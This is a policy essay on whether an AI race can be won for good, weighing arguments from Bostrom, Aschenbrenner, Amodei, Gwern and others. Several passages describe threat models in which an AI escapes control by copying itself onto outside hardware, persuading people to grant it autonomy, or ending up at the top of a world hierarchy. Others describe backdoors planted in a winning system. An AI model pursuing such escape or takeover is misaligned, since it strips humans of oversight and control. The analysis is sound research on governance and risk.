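# Whether AI competition can be won for good or failure only deferred, and what follows for long-run governance

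## What winning an AI competition could mean

The AI race is the competition among companies and states, above all in the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence and be first to gain economic and military power from it. Politicians often speak of it as a race that somebody will win. On 14 September 2026 President Donald Trump wrote on his social media platform, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and added that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead, as Scribner reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). His government had adopted the same aim a year earlier in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has "Winning the Race" on its cover. The introduction, signed by Trump's advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, describes a race for "global dominance", likens it to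 the space race and calls the plan a "roadmap to victory".

In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, archived by AGORA), Trump's advisers describe a fairly modest victory. They write that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's technical standards and gain economic and military benefits. Trump's epigraph goes further and asks the country to "achieve and maintain" unchallenged technological dominance. The plan relies on ordinary means, such as export controls on chips and help for American firms selling abroad. The advisers don't claim that victory would make AI safe, and they ask for "constant vigilance" against misuse, theft and unforeseen risks. In a later chapter, the government admits that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output.

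Trump himself has come closer to tying safety to victory. AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports that he argued in Ireland, the day before his post, that winning would help address the risks. This is AP's paraphrase, and the article quotes nothing from him that explains how. In another post, reproduced in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he called AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX". If he is right, there is no such danger for a victory to remove, and the safety argument for winning no longer applies.

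### Two questions in one slogan

The slogan combines two separate questions, whether the winner's advantage lasts and whether the danger ends for everyone. The danger is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that nobody can ever remove. The possible answers to the two questions combine to give four kinds of world. The examples are only illustrations and need not be likely.

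| | The danger ends | The danger does not end |
|---|---|---|
| **The advantage lasts** | A coalition of democracies builds the strongest AI first, keeps it under control, and brings every other state into a ban on dangerous systems that holds. | A dictator commands AI that can stop every rival project and every revolt, and he hands it on to a successor of his choosing. |
| **The advantage fades** | The leading country loses its lead within a few years, but by then engineers everywhere know how to keep AI under control, and rival states inspect one another's data centres. | Competitors copy the leader's systems within a year, and each goes on to build something stronger that it understands less well. |

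The coalition's world is presumably what most people picture when they hear that America must win. The dictator's world complicates that slogan, because he has also won by any ordinary measure and his advantage lasts, but his dominance is a catastrophe for everyone else. The ruler need not be human. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state with a decisive advantage could turn international relations from anarchy, where no authority stands above the states, into hierarchy. They add that an AI that escaped human control might end up at the top of that hierarchy. In that case, the country that built the AI would lose everything as a result of coming first in the race.

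The world of mutual inspection has no winner in Trump's sense, but it is still a permanent win for humanity, meaning a state in which the danger of existential catastrophe stays low for good. If competitors simply copy the leader and carry on, the leader's success has at most deferred failure, delaying it without a lasting reduction in risk. Deferral can still be well worth having, since a ten-year delay gives everyone alive ten more years of life and allows ten more years of research.

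It is also unclear who "the winner" would be. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues from the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, warns of "snap coups" inside a victorious state. An engineer or a foreign hacker might plant a hidden means of access in the winning system. Whoever controlled the system could then override the existing political and military authorities, and would have little reason to fear voters or courts. The coalition's victory could therefore end in dictatorship even if no foreign rival caught up.

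### From a lead to control

A lead in AI is the time or capability by which one actor is ahead of the next. Much would still have to happen before that actor ruled the world, and writers on the subject have names for the steps.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most such tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall and colleagues suggest that superintelligence might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. Political usage is looser. In October 2026, Trump declared that "Super Intelligence" should replace the term "artificial intelligence", which would extend the word to all AI, including simple systems such as spam filters (De La Garza, *Trump declares new 'enemy' of the White House*, 2026).

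An intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating progress in which AI systems take over part of the work of designing and training their successors. The successors do that work better, so the next generation arrives sooner. Better systems may also speed up the design and manufacture of chips, whose scarcity would otherwise slow progress. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably under way, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. They also report the sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement and production. An explosion matters for winning because it might turn a lead of months into one that nobody can close. If it never comes, or if rivals go through it almost together, being first may bring no more advantage than it has in other industries.

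The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In a post on the case for racing, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz treats two later phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term: "robust military superiority", from an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and "decisive economic and military advantage", from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. These phrases don't seem equivalent to it, because a country can be far stronger than its rivals and still be unable to make them obey.

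Mateusz's examples support this. The United States was much more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and in his judgement it failed in all three. Iraq is debatable, since the invasion did remove the regime. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where a few hundred people at most, with stone-age tools, have long kept outsiders away, often by force. This example is weaker because, as he grants, outsiders have had little to gain by prevailing there. He then imagines two scenarios. In one, the United States could defeat the whole BRICS bloc, which includes China and Russia, but only with sizeable losses. In the other, it bargains from strength but must still compromise. Newspapers would report either outcome as an American victory in the AI race, even though the United States would not have a decisive strategic advantage in either case.

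Mateusz also separates four claims that advocates of seeking such an advantage tend to conflate: that AI could confer it at all, that it would be good for the United States to gain it first, that the country could do so soon enough to justify the expense, and that trying remains its best option once rivals react. Someone could accept all four and still expect the danger to continue afterwards.

An actor that fully used a decisive advantage would create a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A conquering state or an AI that had taken over would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world body that could settle the largest questions and enforce its decisions. States could found such a body by treaty. A singleton therefore need not be a tyranny, and objections to tyranny don't necessarily apply to it. "Unipolar" is a weaker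 term. A unipolar world has one dominant power, but lesser states may still run most of their own affairs. A multipolar world has several powers, none of which can dominate the rest.

A state could have this control over other people for a while without controlling its AI. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. Amadori and colleagues list several ways this might happen. A system might copy itself onto hardware that its makers do not manage, or persuade people to grant it more autonomy. Institutions might also hand AI systems one decision after another, for fear of falling behind less hesitant competitors, until switching the systems off is no longer practical. That loss may be so gradual that nobody notices when it happens.

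Lock-in is an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is very unlikely to change. Extinction is the clearest case, and a tyranny with no prospect of overthrow would be another. The term is neutral, since a world order that permanently kept criticism of its rulers legal would also have locked something in, and many people would welcome it. Having a lead in an AI competition does not by itself lock anything in.

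### How long a win has to last

People who disagree about winning are often thinking of different stretches of time. The shortest is measured in years, and the prize is a lead in markets or weapons. The Action Plan is concerned with this period. Its signatories write of "near-term execution", and *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the plan as focused largely on near-term actions, without criticising it for that. Lomasky (2025), in *America's AI Race*, writes about the same kind of contest. She grants that being first has clear advantages but denies that the winner takes all, as in the space race.

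Amodei and Aschenbrenner seem to think of winning as establishing a political order that lasts for generations. In Amodei's version, a coalition of democracies gains military superiority, then shares the benefits of powerful AI with a growing number of countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. Such an order might outlive its founders, as the order after 1945 did, and still end eventually.

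Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord are both concerned with the whole future. Ord uses "existential security" for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Writers who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence are also concerned with the whole future, because they believe nobody could reverse the loss. Mateusz says the same of the advocates of racing, who he says want the United States to become the primary arbiter of civilisation's future. However, the phrases he quotes from them describe a political order better than they describe the whole future.

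The term "AI race" now implies longer-term stakes than it once did. Mateusz finds that earlier talk of a race was at the least ambiguous between a bid for world domination and ordinary economic competition. In 2023, for instance, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned the US Senate that regulation might slow American industry and let China progress faster. Mateusz dates the change to 2024, when Aschenbrenner and Amodei published their essays. A commission that advises Congress on relations with China then called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. He notes that critics faulted its report for citing no evidence that the Chinese government sought AGI for a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues likewise judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

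Arguments about winning over one time horizon do not necessarily apply to another. A state might keep a comfortable lead for ten years, which would be a great success on that timescale. But we could infer very little from it about the next thousand years, over which even a small yearly risk adds up.

### How expert opinion divides

Amadori and colleagues sort published expert views into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence controls it, steadily extends its lead through automated research, and can then easily disarm its rivals. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence and is driven extinct or permanently subjugated. Proponents of both think that superintelligence may come within years and that a system with the wrong goals would defeat any human attempt to contain it. They disagree about whether researchers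 will find a reliable method of control in time.

The replacement doctrine is a looser family of views. Its adherents expect AI to take over some or most human work, with effects ranging from very good to very bad, but they expect states, economies and the balance between them to survive in recognisable form. They don't expect anyone to gain control of the world through AI, or AI to take control itself. Most expect slower AI progress than the other two camps do.

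The paper concedes that many experts hedge across the doctrines, and its references to Amodei illustrate this. It cites his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in describing the dominance doctrine and again as an example of the replacement doctrine. It also lists him among people who have estimated the probability of AI catastrophe, which he put at 10 to 25 per cent, including deliberate misuse. The scheme therefore works better as a list of predictions than as a way of sorting people. ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence, which is a reason to check how it words its opponents' views.

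The taxonomy's larger gap is that it omits worlds in which AI could transform everything while several powers keep pace with one another. In every world it includes where AI overturns the existing order, a single actor prevails or humanity loses control. Power stays divided only where AI turns out to be less than revolutionary. Mateusz describes a version of the missing case, in which the United States and China advance more or less symmetrically and neither dares to strike first. He expects it to be dangerous, much like the Cold War, but it is a coherent possibility. Apart from the snap coups, the taxonomy also includes little about what might undo a winner's order after fifty or five hundred years.

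There are three main views on whether an AI competition can be won for good. Some writers hold that the first to build superintelligence could win permanently if it keeps control of the system and uses its advantage to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Others hold that winning only defers failure, because the sources of danger remain afterward and need to cause disaster only once. Still others want no single winner and hope for a lasting balance among many powers, each strong enough to keep the rest in check.

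## The case that the first to build superintelligence could win for good

The argument for a permanent victory has five steps. AI begins to do AI research, so progress accelerates. The leader's progress accelerates first, which widens its lead. The leader turns that lead into military and economic superiority, then uses its superiority to stop rivals from catching up. Finally, the order it sets up preserves itself, so the leader does not have to win again. Bostrom comes closest to defending all five steps, and Aschenbrenner supplies most of the military detail.

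### How a small lead might become a large one

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes the acceleration with a ratio. "Optimisation power" is his term for the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality, and "recalcitrance" is how strongly the problem resists that effort:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

At first, almost all the effort comes from human engineers. As the system gets better at AI research, it contributes more, until at the "crossover" it contributes more than its makers and the rest of the world combined. After that, each improvement also adds to the effort behind the next one. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system supplies all the effort, growth is exponential. Bostrom also describes a faster case, in which steady human effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months before the crossover, which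 implies that recalcitrance falls as the system improves. If it keeps falling in the same way, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable. He offers these as illustrations and concedes that nobody knows how recalcitrance behaves in the relevant range.

This step requires AI to take over the parts of research that hold progress back, and the remaining problems must not get harder faster than the researchers get better. There are some signs that this is beginning. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he sees AI increasingly helping to build its own successors. That fits the period before Bostrom's crossover, when people still supply most of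 the effort, but it is little evidence of how near the crossover is.

Whether acceleration helps the leader more than its rivals depends on how long the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence takes compared with the leader's head start. Bostrom looked at six technology races of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb, satellites and intercontinental missiles, and found that the second country arrived between one and sixty months after the first. If the transition took a few weeks, a project with a typical lead would finish it before anyone else had started. If it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

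The cases in between are less obvious. In Bostrom's example, a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months ahead. The leader finishes in month twelve, while its rival reaches the crossover only in month fifteen. The rival is still six months behind, but six months now represent a far greater difference in capability. The rival will have its own superintelligence in month eighteen unless the leader stops it before then.

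Rivals can also copy, which narrows gaps in most industries. Bostrom replies that copying gets harder once a follower is too far back to understand the leader's methods. He adds that an AI system has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is much less confident about secrecy. He thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, or even the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with the weights of an automated researcher could start its own intelligence explosion. To widen its lead, the leader therefore needs good security as well as fast research, even if leads tend to grow as economic models of the race suppose.

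### From better AI to a stronger army

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as evidence. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the US-led coalition was about the same size or smaller. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, night sights and early stealth aircraft, all of which the Iraqis could understand.

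He then claims that a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence could be equally decisive, because superintelligent researchers might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would roughly match the coalition's 20 or 30. A one-year lead would amount to only ten, so the low end of his range requires faster progress. He suggests that even a few months might be enough if the explosion is rapid, since the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down a rival's forces by hacking alone. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, which is the most contested part of his case.

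The Gulf War shows what superior weapons do to inferior ones on a battlefield. But the coalition had already built its weapons and trained its crews. A country that had only designed better weapons a few months earlier would be in a different position. The coalition also stopped once it had expelled Iraq from Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein ruled for another twelve years. The coalition's superiority, like America's in the wars Mateusz cites, did not bring control.

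Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises a related objection to Amodei, asking how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics should suddenly matter so little. Aschenbrenner's answer is that AI will solve robotics. Factories staffed by robots would then multiply, the leader's economy might grow by tens of per cent a year, and it could produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones. That would work if the leader in AI can also build quickly. But Aschenbrenner observes that over the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he thinks building is the one thing China does better. If victory depends on mass production, a country with slightly worse models and many more factories might convert its AI into military power sooner.

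### Why the leader would act

A leader in AI would lose its superiority over time if it did not use it. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not take charge of the world, so it is reasonable to ask why a leader in AI would behave differently. Bostrom lists several things that discourage human organisations from seizing control. States value what they have more than what they might gain, and will not normally risk all their territory for a ten per cent chance of a tenfold expansion. Many people refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit. Revolutions rarely turn out as their leaders promised, which makes irreversible steps frightening. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and exclude the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can exclude the remaining twenty-five, so all hundred have some reason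 to respect the existing rules. Another deterrent in the 1940s was that conquest by nuclear war would have killed enormous numbers of people.

Bostrom argues that a superintelligent system might have none of these inhibitions. More resources might always serve its goals, it might foresee the consequences of a takeover more clearly, and as a single agent it would have no fellow conspirators. Technology could also make a takeover much easier. He imagines a nation so far ahead that it could disarm every other at the press of a button without injuring anyone, or persuade foreign populations to give up their weapons voluntarily. If such a nation meant to replace national rivalry with fair and representative world government, he isn't sure there would be a convincing moral objection.

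Most of this contrast is between humans and an AI that acts for itself. Leaders who still control their AI keep their scruples and their dislike of risk. They would benefit from the lower cost, better forecasts and reduced need for accomplices, which may well change their minds. But Bostrom's argument is strongest where humans have already lost control, an outcome no government wants.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a post on an internet forum, gives a reason that applies to human governments too. Its author expects AI to shift the balance of power so sharply that one nation may become able to disable the others' militaries, including their nuclear arsenals, with little retaliation. The author argues that this instability cannot last, because it is implausible that several groups would hold a decisive strategic advantage one after another without any of them using it to entrench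 themselves. A government that held back would presumably have to trust the next holder to do the same. The author thinks the instability can end in a unipolar world, a multipolar one or an existential catastrophe.

This is a fairly good argument that somebody will settle the matter, but a weaker one that the settlement will be permanent. The author counts a multipolar world as stable if no nation gains a decisive advantage before the end of this century, which is a long time in diplomacy but not permanent. The odds in the post are also poor for anyone who wants to try. The author gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project seeks sole dominance and a one-in-four chance that such an attempt avoids catastrophe, so the chance of a successful unipolar outcome is about 17 per cent. A successful multipolar outcome gets 25 per cent and catastrophe the remaining 58.

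The leader might not need to attack anyone. Aschenbrenner proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI in return for a share of AI's peaceful benefits and a guarantee that America will not interfere in their affairs. He thinks they would accept because they would have no better option. But nobody could hold America to the guarantee afterwards. Bostrom recalls that in 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans would not share even their technology for milking cows.

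### An order that outlasts its founders

A leader that has stopped its rivals must also prevent new ones from ever arising. Bostrom's idea of a singleton is meant for this. He was using the word by 1998, though he was still looking for a really good definition (Bostrom, 1998). *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) sets two requirements. A singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It need not interfere much beyond that. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that people never noticed it. Even a moral code could qualify if its followers all favoured one another and could detect cheats.

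The paper's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom thinks this is more likely than not, and he points to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. He also expects surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI to make central control easier, although widespread cryptography could make it harder. The historical trend is not very strong evidence, because political authority has in one sense become more divided over the past eighty years. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

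A singleton is attractive because it can solve problems that rival powers cannot, above all arms races. Neither side in an arms race can safely stop alone, but a singleton has nobody to race against, so a permanent win might end the danger as well as the competition. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton that goes bad would face no outside check. When an ordinary state goes bad, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can invade or overtake it, and better-run societies elsewhere show what is possible. He also writes that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if its security technology could suppress every internal challenge. He leaves open whether any technology could do that for centuries, and the same technology would protect a bad order as well as a good one.

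### Who the victor might be

One state could win alone. It would have the simplest chain of command but would give every other country the strongest reason to interfere. Aschenbrenner writes that a dictator with superintelligence could use robotic police who always obey, subject every citizen to lie detection, and eliminate the risk of a coup. He thinks anyone would find this power hard to resist, and hopes Americans would rely on the wisdom of the framers of their constitution. But the robotic police would be just as obedient to an elected president who refused to leave office. To win on everyone's behalf, a single state would need limits on its own rulers that still hold once its armed forces no longer depend on human soldiers who might refuse an order.

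Amodei's alternative, set out in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, is a coalition of democracies that gains military superiority by securing its own supply of chips and denying them to adversaries. The coalition then shares the benefits of AI until its remaining opponents do better by joining than by competing. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the upper hand that democracies had at the end of the Cold War. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark reports that Amodei and the research organisation RAND call the strategy the "entente", while others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Tegmark considers it fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests.

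In a coalition, more people can object if one member abuses its power. In practice, though, the allies might have little say. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier. Unless the other members had some control over the systems themselves, a victory for the coalition would in effect be a victory for the United States.

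By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about speed. He now says that companies must improve their models more slowly, and thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. His plan, as The Indian Express describes it, starts with outside evaluators working permanently inside AI companies, continues with common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt at global coordination. He still wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) explains that he wants democracies to stay ahead while they slow down, so the size of their lead limits how far they can slow. Aschenbrenner had already written of being able to "cash in" part of a lead on safety work. Amodei runs one of the companies that would be in the lead, so he has a commercial interest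 in the arrangement, and China's *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes, called his essay an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". If Chinese leaders share that view, global coordination will be hard to achieve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a much narrower kind of victory. He calls it a "pivotal act", a single large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that would destroy the world. His example in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* was a system that burns every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He said he did not advocate this and meant it as a slight overestimate of the power needed. The project would not have to govern anyone or outproduce China, but it would have to trust a very powerful system with at least one dangerous task. Yudkowsky doubts that any system weak enough to be safe could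 carry out such an act. The effects of a single act may also not last. Factories can make new chips, so someone would have to keep preventing dangerous AI from being built, perhaps with a discreet enforcer like the one in Bostrom's paper, or use the interval to find a lasting solution.

States could also create a world authority by consent, and then nobody would need a decisive lead. Bostrom thinks support might grow slowly as global problems become more obvious, or quickly after a disaster, and points out that both the League of Nations and the United Nations followed world wars. A joint AI project might well build superintelligence first if it forced its competitors to stay small and secret. But a country that expects to succeed alone has little reason to share, and each member may suspect the others of diverting results to a secret programme at home. An authority created by consent would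 start with more legitimacy than a conqueror, but its founders would have to agree on it while they still had the power to refuse.

### Putting numbers on the chain

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps has a 70 per cent chance of holding and that the steps are independent. The chance that all five hold is then 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so the conclusion is improbable even though each step is more likely than not. The match with the 17 per cent in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* is a coincidence.

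Several of the steps depend on the same unknown, how fast AI improves once it does its own research, so they are not independent. A very fast explosion would widen the leader's gap, increase its advantage in weapons and give rivals less time to respond. A slow one would reduce all three advantages. We can model this crudely with two equally likely worlds. Each step has a 90 per cent chance in the fast world and a 50 per cent chance in the slow one, so the average for each step is still 70 per cent. The probability that all five hold is about 59 per cent in the fast world and 3 per cent in the slow one. The overall probability is therefore about 31 per cent, almost double the original figure, even though no single step has become more likely.

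This correction applies only if the 70 per cent figures describe each step on its own. If each already means "70 per cent, given that the earlier steps held", then 17 per cent is correct. Yudkowsky has warned of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into stages and forgetting to raise the probabilities of later stages once they have assumed the earlier ones. The chain is also only one route to a permanent win. Others include a pivotal act, which doesn't require economic superiority, and a world authority created by consent, without anyone being overpowered. The chance of a permanent win by some route is therefore higher than the chance that this chain holds.

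Other dependencies push the figure down. A leader whose advantage is visibly growing gives its rivals more reason to sabotage it while they can. More importantly, the five steps do not include the leader's control of its own AI. If the leader lost that control, the AI would rule the permanent order. Adding control as a sixth condition, again with an average chance of 70 per cent, would lower the total from 31 per cent to about 22 if control did not depend on speed. But a fast explosion, which helps the leader against its rivals, also leaves less time to test and correct its AI. If the chance of control is 50 per cent in the fast world and 90 per cent in the slow one, the total is about 16 per cent.

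## The case that winning only defers failure

A country that finished the race a year ahead, with its AI still under control, would have to decide what to do with that year. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern put this problem to advocates of racing by asking "Then what?" in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*.

Gwern imagines that the United States builds AGI a year, or at most two, before China and demonstrates it publicly. Xi Jinping sees his mistake and declares a national emergency. Other countries now know that AGI is possible, and they can borrow, steal or imitate the American version. For about a year, only America has AGIs, millions of them. Gwern suggests four things it might do. It could hack Chinese AI projects as aggressively as possible short of nuclear war. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could buy China off by sharing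 or licensing its AI. Or it could do nothing and enjoy economic growth of 10 per cent or more until the Chinese systems arrive.

Gwern expects governments to choose whichever stopgap is easiest, and he thinks a plan that would work is useless if nobody will carry it out, but he doesn't rebut these options one by one. Each of the four does seem either unlikely to solve the problem or unlikely to be carried out. American hackers would have to keep attacking for as long as China kept rebuilding, and China could disconnect its most important machines from the internet. Bombing would mean attacking a nuclear power without UN approval, because China has a veto in the Security Council. A licence would give away the lead unless it came with limits on what China built next and a way to check them. Waiting is the easiest choice, but it leaves America with an economy about a tenth larger and a rival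 that also has AGI.

Gwern's precedent is the atomic bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. Gwern grants that an attack could in theory have preserved America's nuclear supremacy, but says it was never going to happen. He thinks that once the leaders of the Manhattan Project knew that Germany and Japan had no serious rival projects, they should have asked what would come next.

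Some advocates of racing have an answer. Aschenbrenner wants to offer China a deal, and Bostrom describes a singleton that prevents new rivals from arising. Gwern would ask why they are so sure that a government will follow their plan, whatever happens in the meantime. He also dismisses the idea of asking the AGIs for a way out. That seems too quick, because a superintelligent system might find a cheap and bloodless method that nobody has thought of. But a government that raced in the hope of finding such a method would be relying on a plan that does not exist yet.

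### Competition without a finish line

Gwern's question assumes that there is a moment of victory. Other writers deny this, though for different reasons.

The Harvard economist Jason Furman is mostly concerned with markets. In an interview in Homeland Security Newswire's *Who’ll Win AI Race?* (2026), he says there is no finish line and predicts that the competitors will be "constantly racing". He compares better models to a car whose top speed rises from 300 to 500 miles an hour. A racing driver would care about that, but 100 is plenty for everyone else. Similarly, the best AI may matter to fewer and fewer users. This is a good reason to doubt that one company will dominate AI as Google dominated search. It is less reassuring about security, because Furman's examples of work that needs the best AI are cybersecurity and cutting-edge research, the areas in which Aschenbrenner expects a leader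 to gain its military advantage.

Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, makes a similar argument about strategy in his 2025 annual letter, which Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* Wang thinks China is behind in AI but "not by years", so its laboratories could probably follow an American superintelligence closely. He doubts that America could keep its monopoly unless the advantage was decisive immediately, and notes that it failed to keep the bomb to itself. He would rather talk about winning "the AI future", which also depends on power supplies, manufacturing and how well companies use the technology. In Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues that neither America nor China can achieve true dominance in technology. That would leave two leading powers, perhaps of unequal strength.

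Roggeveen replies to Wang that the race for the bomb did matter during the Second World War, which would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first. It is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made much difference in the Cold War. Whether AI is a race therefore depends on how powerful a weapon it becomes and on whether the situation between America and China resembles the Second World War or the Cold War.

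In *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson say that a lasting military victory would require the winner to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it continually, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to keep it subordinate for good. Anything less would be a temporary lead. They consider an unprovoked attack on a peaceful competitor a moral abomination, and they want politicians to say openly if this is what winning means. Bostrom's permanent win requires something similar, since a singleton has to stop every new challenger, but he can imagine it happening without bloodshed.

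Arbel and Tokson also argue that racing helps the followers. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. But competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. They attribute those leads to industrial capacity, huge investments and manufacturing know-how that is hard to copy. AI developers need these chips, so a country might lose its lead in software and still be ahead in hardware.

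The obvious objection is that an intelligence explosion could make a lead durable. Arbel and Tokson reply that it would do so only if progress were exponential, and they expect diminishing returns. If progress is not exponential, they say, rivals will soon catch up once their own systems begin improving themselves. This may go too far, because a follower could stay a year behind indefinitely, although a year's difference would matter less and less with diminishing returns.

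### How a race could defeat the winner

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, by contrast, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They think nobody would have a reason to race without these assumptions. But they argue that the same assumptions make racing disastrous, because the racer has to get past three dangers in turn.

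The danger of war arises before anyone has built superintelligence. To give its builder a decisive advantage, the system would have to defeat rivals' nuclear deterrents. A rival that expected this would have reason to attack while its weapons still worked, perhaps with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways an American project might avoid a Chinese attack. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then America would have nobody to race. America might hide its progress, but it would have to conceal enormous data centres and their electricity use. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spare time for safety. Espionage poses a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal American research, China keeps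 up, and if they can't, it has more reason to attack.

This stage of the argument assumes governments are much better informed than they may be. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine America or China going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, especially while policymakers think of superintelligence as science fiction. They consider an attack more likely once a rival's AI is visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Governments might therefore ignore the danger for years and then have only months to decide whether to go to war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly entered direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence about real governments, but it shows that people who accept the premises can persuade themselves to attack.

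Loss of control is the next danger. An AI that could overpower the world's strongest armies could presumably overpower its makers' army too, so losing control of it would be fatal to the winner. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it more likely. To provide that advantage, the system would need to outclass every other military and every other advanced AI, which probably requires extremely rapid improvement. Methods of control that worked on earlier systems might then fail before anyone could replace them.

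However, an AI could give a state a decisive advantage without having one itself. If it only designed weapons that soldiers built and operated, it might be unable to turn them against the state. The argument is stronger for autonomous systems, and Katzke and Futerman expect a decisive system to be autonomous because much of its military value would come from acting without human help.

The remaining danger is to the liberal order that America says it is racing to protect. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over other Americans too. To prevent a coup, the AI would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal commands. Somebody would need to define those principles and decide how the AI should interpret them. Katzke and Futerman doubt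 that a fast and secret project would leave time for this, or give the public any say in it. A democracy's victory could still be better than a dictatorship's, but that is a weaker claim than that the race protects democracy.

### Whether either side could afford to hold back

Advocates of racing often reply that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman think it is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. They admit that racing could still be rational. Suppose America sees a 10 per cent chance that its own project will end in loss of control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead if America holds back. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build the system, although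 an agreement that lowered the chance of China going ahead could change its mind.

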